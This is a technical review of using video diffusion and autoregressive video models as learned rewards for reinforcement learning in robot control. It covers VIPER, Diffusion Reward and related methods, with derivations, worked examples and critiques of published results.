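# Video diffusion models as sources of reward for visual control

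## Background: rewards from images, and how a diffusion model scores a video

A video diffusion model is a neural network that produces video by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. People mostly use these models to generate short clips from a sentence or a still image. The same network can also process an existing clip, and from its output a researcher can compute how well the clip fits the training videos. This score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent receives a numerical reward at every step and learns by trial and error to collect more of it. Since 2023, several groups have used video diffusion models to supply the reward for agents that act from camera images, most of them simulated robots.

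### Why rewards are hard to write from pixels

In visual control, the agent receives an observation at each step, normally a colour image. Its policy, a neural network, turns the observation into an action, such as a small movement of a gripper, and the environment returns the next image and a reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over an episode, where the discount factor γ, a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. *Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) treats the image as a full description of the world, which makes the problem a Markov decision process. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as partially observable. This is more accurate, because a single frame does not show how fast a puck is sliding or what the gripper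 hides, and it is one reason to score several frames together.

A sparse reward is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. It is easy to specify but hard to learn from. If an untrained policy moves an arm for 200 steps without touching the door handle, it receives 200 zeros, which don't distinguish its better movements from its worse ones. A dense reward is given at every step and guides the agent towards completion. For picking up a block, it might combine the distance from the gripper to the block, the block's height and its distance from the target.

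A simulator has those distances in memory, but a real robot with a camera has to estimate them from pixels, which is itself a vision problem. Even in simulation, someone has to write a new formula for each behaviour. *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simulated humanoid. Existing algorithms can teach it to stand, but kneeling, doing the splits and standing with hands on hips each need another carefully made reward function.

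Videos of a task done well contain the step-by-step information that a sparse reward lacks, and they can be used without a record of the actions taken. This makes video models an attractive source of reward, though reward is a small part of what roboticists use them for. In *Robotic Video World Models*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) sort the applications into four groups: generating demonstrations for robots to imitate, modelling dynamics and rewards for reinforcement learning, testing policies without hardware, and planning by generating possible futures. Only two of the representative systems in their table predict reward alone, and one of those is not a diffusion model.

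Simulation and planning depend on generated futures, and Mei and colleagues report that current models still produce physically impossible ones, in which objects appear, vanish or deform. A model that scores the agent's own footage has less to get right, because the environment supplies the physics and the model only has to rank what the camera recorded.

### Adding noise and predicting it

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) gives the formulation that most later work follows. The paper deals with still images, but the equations below have the same form for video, with x₀ standing for a frame or a whole clip.

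The forward process takes a clean image x₀ and corrupts it over T steps. Step t shrinks the image slightly and adds Gaussian noise of variance βₜ. Because Gaussian noises add up to Gaussian noise, a single formula gives the result of any number of steps:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each pixel, and ᾱₜ is the product (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βₜ). The step t sets the noise level. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with β rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. With this schedule, the image and the noise have about equal weight at step 250 (0.72 and 0.69). By step 1,000 the image's weight is about 0.006, so x_T is almost pure noise.

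The forward process has no learned parts. The only learned component is the noise predictor ε̂(xₜ, t), a network that estimates ε from the corrupted image and the noise level. Training draws an image, a step and a noise sample at random, and adjusts the network to reduce the denoising error, ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖². Separating noise from an image requires information about what images look like, so the network learns a model of its data.

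To generate a video, the sampler starts from pure noise, then repeatedly calls the network, subtracts part of the predicted noise, and adds a little fresh noise. Each step needs the result of the one before. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives about 1,000 steps as typical for the original method, which is why faster samplers became their own research field. Scoring an existing clip at one noise level takes much less computation, because it only requires adding noise to the clip once, calling the network once, and comparing the predicted noise with the noise that was added.

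The noise level affects what that comparison measures. Lai and colleagues describe generation as a coarse-to-fine process, with global structure settled at high noise levels and detail added at low ones. This suggests that denoising errors mostly reflect layout at high noise levels and texture at low ones. The result also depends on the noise sample, so a reward computed from a single sample will fluctuate even if the frame does not change.

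### Log-likelihood, entropy and the bound

Two quantities recur in these rewards. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed outcome. The entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are over the possible outcomes, regardless of which one occurs.

If only four next frames were possible, a model that had just received a few frames of an arm reaching for a drawer might give them probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The log-likelihood is ln 0.97 = −0.03 if the first frame follows and ln 0.01 = −4.61 if any other does. The entropy, −Σ p ln p, is 0.17 whichever frame follows. If the recent frames looked like nothing in the training videos, the model might instead give each possibility 0.25. The log-likelihood would then be −1.39 whichever frame followed, and the entropy would be 1.39, the maximum for four outcomes.

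A likelihood reward therefore drops as soon as a surprising frame appears. A conditional entropy reward, which is minus the entropy, is −0.17 in the familiar situation and −1.39 in the strange one, and a wrong move affects it only once that move is among the recent frames.

An autoregressive video model, which predicts a video piece by piece, outputs such probabilities directly. A diffusion model does not. The exact probability of x₀ would require adding up every noisy path that could lead to it, which is out of reach, so Ho and colleagues work with a bound. Given x₀, the forward process determines exactly how xₜ₋₁ is distributed once xₜ is known, and the distribution is Gaussian. The model's own denoising step is a Gaussian too, with a fixed variance σₜ². The mismatch between the two, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, comes down to the squared distance between their means, divided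 by 2σₜ², plus a constant. Each mean is a rescaled xₜ minus a multiple of the noise, true noise in one case and predicted noise in the other. The xₜ cancels and the denoising error remains:

−log p(x₀) ≤ Σₜ wₜ · E‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖² + end terms, with wₜ = βₜ² / (2σₜ²(1 − βₜ)(1 − ᾱₜ))

E is the average over noise samples. The end terms account for the constants, the small difference between x_T and pure noise, and the last step back to whole-number pixel values. Small denoising errors across the noise levels therefore guarantee a high likelihood. But a clip with a worse bound than another may still have the higher true likelihood.

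The weights vary widely between steps. With σₜ² = βₜ, one of the two settings that Ho and colleagues tried, w falls from about 0.27 at step 2 to about 0.005 at step 250. Their preferred training loss drops the weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the network trained on the true bound reached 3.70 bits per dimension (lower is better) and the one trained on this simplified loss reached 3.75. But the simplified loss did much better on FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, scoring 3.17 against 13.51 for the true bound. They also found that more than half of the code length, which is the likelihood in another unit, described details too fine to see. If the same holds for robot video, a faithful likelihood score would depend much more on imperceptible texture than on whether the gripper is holding the block.

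Kingma and Gao (2023) showed in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* that the common training losses differ only in how they weight the denoising error across noise levels. The likelihood bound weights the error equally over λ = log(ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ)), the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. To get a likelihood from a diffusion model, one should therefore average the denoising error evenly over λ. The error at a single chosen noise level may be a useful score, but it is not a likelihood. Kingma and Gao also note that diffusion models trained on the bound had by then reached state-of-the-art likelihoods on image benchmarks, so the weak likelihoods of 2020 were not inherent in the approach.

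### Conditions and compressed frames

The score so far does not depend on a task, so a plausible video of a robot standing idle can score well. Conditioning ties the score to a task by giving the network another input c alongside the noisy frame, so that it predicts the noise given c. When c is the last few frames, the model represents what tends to come next, which after training on expert videos is what an expert would do next. When c is a sentence, the model represents footage that matches the sentence. Designers usually feed in text through cross-attention, which lets each part of the video features draw on the relevant words, and often join images directly to the input.

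Many text-conditioned models can also make an unconditional prediction, without the prompt, because they are trained for classifier-free guidance. In this technique, one network learns to make both kinds of prediction, and the sampler amplifies the difference between them so that the output follows the prompt more closely. The difference is also useful for a reward. Both predictions start from the same noisy frame, so subtracting the unconditional prediction from the conditional one removes much of what depends on the frame alone and leaves the effect of the prompt.

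Working on raw pixels takes a lot of computation at high resolution, so most current systems first compress each frame into a latent code, a much smaller array from which a decoder can rebuild the picture. Wang and colleagues use an encoder that compresses in time as well as space. They report latent frames with four channels and one eighth of the original height and width, so a 480 × 480 colour image shrinks from 691,200 numbers to 14,400.

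Huang and colleagues use a discrete code instead. Their encoder, a VQ-GAN, replaces patches of the image with entries from a learned codebook, so a frame becomes a grid of tokens. The Gaussian formula above no longer applies literally, because a corrupted frame consists of random tokens and the model outputs probabilities over codebook entries. The likelihood bound carries over, with sums over tokens in place of squared errors. Either kind of compression can limit the reward, because a score computed from the code can't account for a small object or slight contact that the encoder drops.

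### From model to reward

Researchers have turned video diffusion models into rewards in three main ways.

- Diffusion Reward, the method of Huang and colleagues, trains on expert videos and rewards the agent when the model is certain about the next frame.
- TADPoLe, the method of Luo and colleagues, takes a pretrained model, denoises the agent's frames with and without a text prompt, and rewards behaviour for which the prompt makes a difference; Video-TADPoLe does the same with short clips.
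- GenReward, the method of Wang and colleagues, generates a video of the task and rewards resemblance to it.

The usual point of comparison is VIPER, a method from 2023 that uses an autoregressive video model and a likelihood reward.

### Benchmarks and learning algorithms

Most of the evidence comes from a few simulated test beds. Meta-World is a collection of tabletop tasks for a robot arm with a gripper, such as placing an object on a shelf. Adroit has a many-jointed robot hand that must perform tasks such as opening a door. The DeepMind Control Suite consists of simulated bodies to balance or move, from simple mechanisms up to the Humanoid and the Dog, which Luo and colleagues chose for their difficulty. A distracting variant of the suite changes the background. RLBench is another set of robot arm tasks, and Wang and colleagues use videos from it as source material for goal videos. Atari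 is a set of old console games played from the screen with a handful of joystick actions. These environments have their own scoring functions, so an experimenter can train a policy on a learned reward and then measure the policy's true return, which is its total score under the benchmark's function.

Three learning algorithms appear repeatedly, and any of them can take its reward from a video model. DrQ-v2 learns a policy directly from stored experience and randomly shifts the camera images so that the policy does not depend on exact pixel positions. TD-MPC learns a compact model of the environment and plans a few steps ahead before each action. According to Luo and colleagues, it was the first documented method to solve the Dog tasks when given the true reward. DreamerV3 also learns a model of the environment, but trains its policy on trajectories imagined inside that model. Luo and colleagues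 trained with TD-MPC and Wang and colleagues with DreamerV3, so differences between their published scores on the same benchmark may come from the learning algorithm as much as from the reward.

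## Rewarding what a next-frame predictor finds likely

VIPER (Video Prediction Rewards) trains an autoregressive video model on expert footage, then rewards an agent for producing footage that the model assigns a high probability. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*.

### From expert videos to a reward

The video model's training has two stages. In the first, a VQ-GAN, the kind of encoder that Diffusion Reward later used, learns to turn each frame into a grid of discrete codes. In the second, a transformer of a design called VideoGPT learns to predict those codes one at a time. To predict a code it uses the codes that precede it in the same frame and all the codes of the recent frames. With zₜ for the codes of frame t, zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ for the i-th of them and k for the number of earlier frames in the context, the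 log-probability of a frame is a sum:

ln p(zₜ | zₜ₋ₖ … zₜ₋₁) = Σᵢ ln p(zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ | zₜ⁽¹⁾ … zₜ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾, zₜ₋ₖ … zₜ₋₁)

Training raises this sum on the expert videos. Both networks then stay frozen while the agent learns. At each step the agent acts, the environment returns a new frame xₜ₊₁, and the encoder converts it to codes. The transformer processes these together with the codes of the recent frames and outputs a probability for each code that actually occurred. The sum of the logarithms is the reward:

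rₜ = ln p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋ₖ … xₜ)

Computing the reward takes one pass through the transformer, because the new frame already exists and doesn't have to be generated. Strictly speaking, the reward is a likelihood of codes, not pixels. Several code grids can represent nearly the same picture, and an exact pixel likelihood would require summing over all of them.

Because the reward sums log-probabilities over all the codes, a small drop in every code's probability can lower it as much as a large drop in a few. Suppose the encoder produces an 8 × 8 grid and the transformer gives each of the 64 codes a probability of 0.9. The reward is 64 × ln 0.9, or −6.7. If the gripper strays from the experts' path and two codes fall to 0.01, the reward drops to −15.7. If instead the lamps dim and every code falls to 0.78, the reward drops to −15.9, although the robot has done nothing wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues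 (2026) measured this sensitivity in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* by changing only the picture in expert videos from Meta-World. A heavy change of lighting shifted VIPER's reward by 49.7%, and turning the camera by 8 degrees shifted it by 40.9%.

The length of the context matters too. With no earlier frames, the reward would only measure whether each frame looks like an expert's, and an agent could earn a high reward by holding one good pose. Escontrela and colleagues' example code for the Control Suite uses a context of 16 frames and a frame skip of 4, but their paper lists a frame skip of 1. With a skip of 4, 16 frames cover about four times as much of the movement, so the results of a replication could depend on which setting it uses.

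### Why likelihood alone is the wrong target

The most probable video is often not one that an expert would produce. Escontrela and colleagues illustrate this with a weighted coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. A typical run of 1,000 flips has about 600 heads and 400 tails. Any particular sequence with those counts has a log-probability of 600 ln 0.6 + 400 ln 0.4, or about −673, so it is less likely than 1,000 heads in a row, which has a log-probability of 1,000 ln 0.6, or about −511.

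All heads is therefore the most probable single sequence, about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any one sequence with 600 heads. Its probability is still only about 10⁻²²², so nobody would ever see it. Sequences with 600 heads turn up because there are more than 10²⁹⁰ of them. A learner that maximised likelihood alone would choose all heads. In robot footage, the counterpart might be an arm that stays in a pose where the next frame is easy to predict.

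The remedy is to match the whole distribution of expert videos. Let q be the distribution of videos that the agent produces and p the distribution that the video model has learned. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p is the average, over the agent's own videos, of the difference between their log-probabilities under q and under p:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[ln q(x₁ … x_T) − ln p(x₁ … x_T)]

The chain rule of probability splits ln p into one term per frame. The average of −ln q is by definition the entropy H(q). Leaving out the first frame, which the agent doesn't control, this gives

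KL(q‖p) = −E_q[Σₜ ln p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ)] − H(q)

The sum inside the brackets is the total VIPER reward, apart from the limit on how many past frames the model can use. To reduce the divergence, the agent has to earn a high likelihood reward and keep its videos varied. Three ways of producing 1,000 coin flips show how the terms trade off, where p is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

| How the agent produces flips | Average log-probability under p | Entropy of its sequences | KL divergence |
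|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | −511 | 0 | 511 |
| Heads with probability 0.6 | −673 | 673 | 0 |
| Heads with probability 0.5 | −714 | 693 | 20 |

Always playing heads gets the highest likelihood, although it is by far the worst match to the right distribution. The fair coin comes close to that distribution but gets the lowest likelihood.

An agent can't easily compute H(q), because that would take a second density model, fitted to its own videos and refitted whenever its behaviour changed. Escontrela and colleagues substitute an exploration bonus, which gives the full reward

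rₜ = ln p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋ₖ … xₜ) + β · rₜ(exploration)

They used two existing bonuses. Plan2Explore trains several models to predict what happens next and rewards the agent for reaching states where their predictions disagree. Random network distillation (RND) trains a network to imitate the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialized network and rewards the agent for reaching states where the imitation is still poor, which tend to be states the agent has rarely visited.

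Neither bonus is the entropy H(q) in the derivation, which stays in the objective permanently. Both bonuses tend to shrink as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings. The derivation also implies β = 1 only if the bonus equals −ln q, in the same units as the likelihood. It therefore shows why the agent needs some pressure towards variety, but the amount has to be found by experiment. In the tests by Escontrela and colleagues, behaviour collapsed without the bonus and β = 1 worked better. Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, got more mixed results on three Control Suite tasks. Removing the bonus helped on some tasks but badly hurt performance on others, such as Cheetah-run, and β = 1 was the most consistent setting.

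### The 28 tasks

Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, seven Atari games and six RLBench tasks. They used DreamerV3 as the learning algorithm in all three suites and also ran DrQ, the predecessor of DrQ-v2, on the Control Suite. The expert videos for the Control Suite and Atari came from agents already trained on the true reward, while those for RLBench came from a motion planner with access to the simulator's state.

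One comparison agent trained on the true reward. The other used adversarial motion priors (AMP), a method first developed for animating simulated characters. AMP trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's transitions from the experts', and rewards the agent when the discriminator classifies its transitions as the experts'. Like VIPER, AMP needs only expert footage, but its reward keeps changing as the discriminator learns, while VIPER's model is fixed before the agent starts training.

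Escontrela and colleagues report that VIPER reaches expert-level control on a wide range of tasks in the three suites without using the benchmarks' own rewards during the agent's training, and that it performs better overall than AMP. They plot the per-suite and per-task results but give no table of scores, so small gaps between VIPER and the agent trained on the true reward are hard to judge.

What "expert-level" means also depends on the source of the videos. On the Control Suite and Atari, VIPER recovered behaviour that reinforcement learning had already found using the true reward. This is a sound test of whether video carries enough information to replace the reward, but it doesn't show that the method would work from footage of people or on a task where no agent has yet succeeded. On RLBench, the true reward is a weaker baseline because it is sparse, so an agent trained on a dense learned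 reward could outperform one trained on the true reward without matching the experts.

The advantage over adversarial training has some independent support. Yang and colleagues rebuilt two adversarial methods on DreamerV3, so that a weak learning algorithm could not explain a poor result. Both methods still performed poorly and had unstable learning curves. Unlike in the original setting, the agent did not look like the expert in the videos. Each result is also an average over only three runs.

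The original paper also describes behaviour that raised the reward without achieving the task, such as robots standing still, and steps taken to counter it, such as hiding the scoreboard in Atari games. In one test, the video model scored a combination of robot arm and task that did not appear in its training videos.

### Why an autoregressive model

Any video model that gives a likelihood, or a usable approximation to one, could replace VideoGPT. Escontrela and colleagues mention diffusion models as an option, but they chose an autoregressive model because it can represent complicated distributions and still compute likelihoods quickly. Speed matters because every step of the agent's experience needs a score.

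Escontrela and colleagues tested this choice against MaskGIT, which fills in many codes of a frame in parallel over a few rounds. They built a version of similar size that used MaskGIT within each frame and predicted the frames in order. Agents trained on its reward did substantially worse. They suggest that parallel prediction makes the likelihoods noisier. The MaskGIT version was also slower, since it needed up to eight passes where VideoGPT needed one.

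Noise would also be a concern for a diffusion model, because its score depends on the noise sample. But we can't tell from the MaskGIT result how a diffusion reward would have performed, and the main argument against diffusion in 2023 was that it was slow.

Exact likelihoods are still hard to compute for this family of models. *ReWorld* (2026) uses flow-based video models, close relatives of diffusion models that follow a continuous path from noise to video. Computing a clip's exact log-likelihood requires integrating the trace of the network's Jacobian (the matrix of its derivatives) along that path, which *ReWorld* treats as infeasible for high-dimensional video. It uses the denoising error as a proxy instead, so a clip that the model denoises easily counts as likely. *ReWorld* does this to fine-tune a video generator, but computing VIPER's reward with a diffusion model would involve the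 same difficulty.

### Likelihood rewards since 2025

The closest recent descendant is XIPER, by Yang and colleagues. It keeps VideoGPT, the 16-frame context, the Plan2Explore bonus and DreamerV3, and adds a translation network, T, that redraws the agent's frames in the style of the expert videos before scoring them. The reward becomes ln p(T(xₜ₊₁) | T(xₜ₋ₖ) … T(xₜ)) plus the bonus. The translation network learns from unpaired footage of random movements in both settings, so it doesn't need matching recordings of the same movement.

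Yang and colleagues tested XIPER on eight Control Suite tasks in which the experts were orange and the agent grey, and on three in which the agent had a thicker body. It had the highest return on most of the tasks. Unmodified VIPER coped fairly well with the change of colour but failed with the thicker bodies. The translation model that XIPER adds can also cause it to fail. On Cartpole-balance, where the agent must keep a pole upright, learning collapsed when the translation model was slightly worse.

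They also report that XIPER's reward tracked the true reward closely over 100 Cheetah-run trajectories. Those trajectories came from random and expert policies, which are easy to tell apart. During training, an agent spends most of its time between those extremes, where the reward has to rank small improvements.

Li and colleagues argue that a high likelihood shows that the current movement looks like expert footage, but not whether the agent is getting closer to finishing the task. They retrained VIPER's model on expert videos of 12 Meta-World tasks and four from ManiSkill, another simulated manipulation benchmark, and added its reward to a sparse success reward and an RND bonus. The control condition used only the success reward and the bonus.

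| Reward | Meta-World, final success | ManiSkill, final success |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse success reward and RND | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| The same, plus VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% |

Adding the likelihood reward made the agents worse on both benchmarks. This result counts against VIPER, though the test differed from the original one in ways that may have hurt VIPER's performance. Li and colleagues trained the agents with DrQ-v2 instead of DreamerV3, and they used the same weights for every learned reward on a given task, without tuning the balance for VIPER in particular. They were also comparing VIPER with their own method. The tasks differed too. Many of the original 28 involve continuous movement such as walking, where looking like an expert at every moment nearly amounts to success, whereas a robot placing an object has to complete the placement.

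In another test relevant to the lack of direction, they corrupted 16 expert videos from each of two sets of real robot footage and recorded how the reward changed. Shuffling chunks of the video lowered VIPER's reward by 6.0% on one set and 11.8% on the other, so the model had learned something about the order of events. But duplicating frames, so that the robot made less progress, raised the reward by 7.0% and 5.3%.

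*RLVR-World* (2025) found a related bias in generation, where its video model, trained on likelihood, tended to repeat frames when predicting several steps ahead. Further training directly on measures of video quality cut the repetition rate from 48.6% to 9.9%. Repeating the last frame is often a safe prediction, and a reward built on such predictions will tend to favour an agent that barely moves.

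Li and colleagues' method, DiTaR, replaces the absolute score with its change over time. A flow-based model measures how far a short clip departs from the model's prediction for the task, and a score φₜ between 0 and 1 rises as that departure shrinks. The reward is φₜ − φₜ₋₄. When these rewards are summed over an episode, most of the scores cancel, leaving the last few minus the first few, so before normalisation an agent gains nothing by staying in a familiar pose. In their ablation, the differenced reward sped up learning on several tasks, including pulling a coffee mug and opening a tap, but had little effect on a dial-turning task.

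DiTaR reached 94.3% on Meta-World and 87.5% on ManiSkill. Differencing accounts for only part of its lead over VIPER, because DiTaR also conditions on a written instruction, trains mostly on large collections of real robot video and filters out visual detail unrelated to the task. It still depends on the sparse success reward, which the original VIPER did not use. *Dream2Reward* (2026) moves further from likelihood. Its generative model predicts the change that a successful attempt would produce, and the reward depends on how well the observed change matches that prediction.

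## Training on expert videos and rewarding predictable continuations

Diffusion Reward learns from the same kind of expert videos as VIPER, but it replaces VIPER's autoregressive transformer with a diffusion model and VIPER's likelihood reward with a conditional entropy reward. Huang and colleagues released the method as a preprint in December 2023 and presented it at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) in 2024.

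### From expert videos to a sampled next frame

The experiments used seven Meta-World tasks and three Adroit tasks. A scripted controller from the Meta-World code produced 20 videos per Meta-World task, and policies from an earlier reinforcement learning method produced 50 per Adroit task. Both collections are small, with 5,039 frames for Meta-World (about 36 per video) and 3,346 for Adroit (about 22 per video). The videos have no task labels, so only the images show whether the arm should be closing a door or pulling a lever.

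The procedure has five steps.

1. Train the encoder. A VQ-GAN learns to turn each 64 × 64 colour frame into an 8 × 8 grid of tokens, with 1,024 possible values per token. This reduces a frame from 12,288 numbers to 64 tokens.
2. Train the video model. VQ-Diffusion, originally a text-to-image model for this kind of token grid, learns to restore a corrupted grid given the grids of the two previous frames. Those two frames supply 128 tokens, which enter the network through cross-attention.
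3. Sample a next frame. While the agent learns, encode its two most recent frames, fill a new grid with random tokens, and denoise it in ten steps.
4. Estimate the negative entropy from that denoising run.
5. Standardise the estimate. Subtract its mean over the expert videos and divide by its standard deviation there.

Huang and colleagues added the last step because the raw estimate varied widely between tasks, partly due to differences in the objects and their movements. If the estimate averages −40 on the expert videos with a standard deviation of 5, a history that scores −50 receives −2. Typical expert behaviour receives about 0 on every task, so the score can be combined with other rewards without choosing new weights for each task. The full reward also includes an RND exploration bonus and the sparse success reward.

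### Estimating the entropy

Computing the entropy exactly would require the probability of every possible next frame. Each frame is a grid of 64 tokens, and each token can take 1,024 values, which gives more than 10¹⁹² possible grids. The method therefore estimates the entropy from sampled frames. It also replaces each log-probability with the likelihood bound.

Let c be the two past frames, z⁰ a next frame, and zᵗ the same frame after corruption to noise level t. The corruption process is q, and p is the model. The bound on the log-likelihood is then

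ln p(z⁰ | c) ≥ E[ ln p(z⁰ | z¹, c) − Σₜ KL(q(zᵗ⁻¹ | zᵗ, z⁰) ‖ p(zᵗ⁻¹ | zᵗ, c)) ] − KL(q(zᵀ | z⁰) ‖ p(zᵀ))

where the sum runs from t = 2 to T. As in the Gaussian case, each KL term in the sum measures the mismatch between the exact reverse step, q, and the model's own step, p, which now also depends on the history. If the history almost determines what comes next, the two nearly coincide and the term is close to zero. If many different frames could follow, p spreads its probability over them and the term grows. The final KL term is close to zero for any frame.

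In an appendix, Huang and colleagues print their simplified reward formula with plus signs before the KL terms, which conflicts with the standard derivation. The usual training loss, given in the online tutorial *Minimum Math Review for Diffusion LM*, is −ln p(x₀ | x₁) plus the KL terms. The bound on the log-likelihood is minus that loss, so every KL term needs a minus sign. The main text of the ECCV paper is consistent with the standard version. It defines the reward as the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability of the whole denoising path to the corruption process's probability, and expanding this gives minus signs before the KL terms.

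The printed sum's limits, t = 1 to T − 1, are also wrong. At t = 1, q puts all its probability on z⁰, so the KL term is exactly −ln p(z⁰ | z¹, c). Because of the printed plus sign, this term cancels the first term of the formula and leaves only a sum of mismatches. An agent trained on the printed formula would receive more reward in situations that the model predicts poorly.

In the experiments, expert videos instead score above random ones, so the error is probably in the printed formula, not the software. The weights that Huang and colleagues released can't confirm this, because training the diffusion model doesn't involve the reward formula. Anyone who reimplements the method should subtract the KL terms and check that expert videos outside the training set score higher than random behaviour.

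Calling the reward a "bound" is also a problem, because the inequality above holds when the noisy grids come from the corruption process, but Huang and colleagues take them from the same denoising run that generated z⁰. Averaged over such runs, the log-ratio is never below the true negative entropy, whereas the average of the standard bound is never above it. The two averages are equal only if the model's denoising exactly reverses the corruption. It is safer to treat the reward as an estimate of the entropy that could be too high or too low, especially since the ten-step sampler is also an approximation.

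### What a surprising frame earns

Suppose an agent is pushing a mug and three next frames are possible. If the situation resembles the expert videos, the model assigns them probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The two less likely frames show other ways of pushing that also work. If the situation is unfamiliar, the model assigns each frame a probability of one third.

| Recent frames | Next frame the agent reaches | Likelihood reward | Entropy reward |
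|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The expected one | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| Familiar | A good but unexpected one | −3.00 | −0.39 |
| Unfamiliar | Any of the three | −1.10 | −1.10 |

The likelihood reward gives a good but unusual push a lower score than anything the agent could do in the unfamiliar situation. The entropy reward depends only on the history, so it doesn't penalise the push itself.

The unusual push doesn't reduce the agent's reward if it leads to a position from which the model can again predict what follows. If it leads somewhere unlike the expert videos, the reward falls shortly afterwards. This gives an agent more freedom to explore than a likelihood reward does.

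A bad move lowers the reward after only a short delay. In the published pseudocode, the reward for step k uses frames k − 2 and k − 1, while the action at step k produces frame k + 1. Taken literally, this means an action first affects the entropy reward two steps later. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, a reward two steps away keeps 98% of its value. DrQ-v2, the learning algorithm, also sums three consecutive rewards before adding an estimate of later rewards, which is just enough to include the first reward the action affects.

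A bigger weakness is that the model can be uncertain for reasons unrelated to the agent's skill. When experts choose between several good routes, the next frame is hard to predict, so the reward drops even for perfect behaviour. Something similar may have happened in two Meta-World tasks, Door Close and Reach, where the video model sometimes mispredicted the coloured marker that shows the target. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why learning started slowly in those tasks. In two door-opening tasks, the reward also fell near the end of the episode, when an agent would be about to succeed, possibly because the model had trouble predicting how the door moves.

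The estimate is also noisy, because Huang and colleagues sample only one next frame per step. In the mug example, one sample from the familiar situation gives −0.11 nine times out of ten and −3.00 otherwise, so one step in ten would look worse than the unfamiliar situation, which always gives −1.10. Averaging over 25 independent steps reduces the standard deviation to about 0.17, well below the gap of 0.70 between the two situations' averages. The real estimator is probably less noisy, because it combines 64 tokens and its KL terms average over each token's possible values.

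### Random actions and the variety of predictions

The method assumes that the model's predictions vary less after expert behaviour than after poor behaviour. To test this, Huang and colleagues replaced some of the expert's actions with random ones in the seven Meta-World tasks. They then generated videos from the resulting histories and measured how much those videos differed from each other.

They used three measures of similarity between images. SSIM compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images. PSNR is based on pixel errors and is also higher for more similar images. LPIPS measures the distance between features that an image-recognition network extracts, so a higher value means the images differ more.

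| Share of random actions | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (expert) | 0.941 | 29.91 | 0.0171 |
| 25% | 0.901 | 26.01 | 0.0371 |
| 50% | 0.894 | 25.65 | 0.0421 |
| 75% | 0.844 | 22.60 | 0.0645 |
| 100% | 0.829 | 22.25 | 0.0597 |

By SSIM and PSNR, the predictions become more varied with every increase in random actions. LPIPS breaks the pattern at the end, where fully random behaviour gives less variety than 75% random actions. That reversal is small compared with the spread within each group, which is about 0.037 for both, so it may be noise. But it does mean that the measure can't reliably rank bad behaviour against worse behaviour, which is what an untrained agent needs at the start. (The table also lists a spread of 0.730 for the SSIM of random behaviour. SSIM lies between −1 and 1, so a standard deviation that large around a mean of 0.829 is impossible. The intended figure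 was probably 0.073.)

The model had trained on the same expert trajectories used in this test. LPIPS more than doubles between 0% and 25% random actions, and some of that increase could come from the trajectories differing from the training videos rather than from less skilful actions.

A second test distinguishes better between the two explanations. Huang and colleagues scored expert videos from the training set, expert videos from outside it, and videos in which 25% of the actions were random. On the new expert videos, VIPER's likelihood reward dropped noticeably, although the behaviour was just as good, while the entropy rewards stayed close to their level on the training videos. This was also true of entropy computed from VideoGPT, VIPER's transformer, though the diffusion model did better.

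The results were less clear on Adroit, where the diffusion model gave flawed behaviour higher rewards than VideoGPT did. Huang and colleagues suggest that the larger range of hand movements and the very different scenes may explain this. Yet two Adroit tasks, Door and Hammer, later showed some of the largest gains from Diffusion Reward. Evidently, how well a reward separates recorded videos does not reliably predict how much it helps an agent learn.

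### Results on the ten tasks

All methods in the main comparison used DrQ-v2 and received the sparse success reward. One baseline used only this reward, and another added the RND bonus. The other baselines were AMP, VIPER and VIPER with a standardised reward. Each result is an average of five runs. The agents trained for 3 million frames on each Adroit task and between about 0.5 million and 15 million on the Meta-World tasks, depending on difficulty.

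Huang and colleagues report improvements of 38% on Meta-World and 35% on Adroit over the best baseline, but they don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. If the best baseline succeeded 60% of the time, a 38% improvement could mean a success rate of 98% if measured in percentage points, or about 83% if relative.

The sparse reward was enough for progress on simple tasks such as Reach and Dial Turn. Adding RND helped on moderately hard ones, including pushing a mug and fitting a nut onto a peg. Neither was enough for the Adroit hand, which has 28 action dimensions in the Door task, compared with four for the Meta-World arm. A hand that explores at random almost never grasps the handle, so it is unlikely to earn the success reward. Diffusion Reward had its clearest lead on Door and Hammer. On Pen, where the hand must turn a pen to a target orientation, no method reached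 60%.

AMP beat RND on the easier tasks but fell behind on harder ones such as Lever Pull and Hammer. AMP had no exploration bonus in this comparison, so Diffusion Reward's lead over it reflects the bonus as well as the video model.

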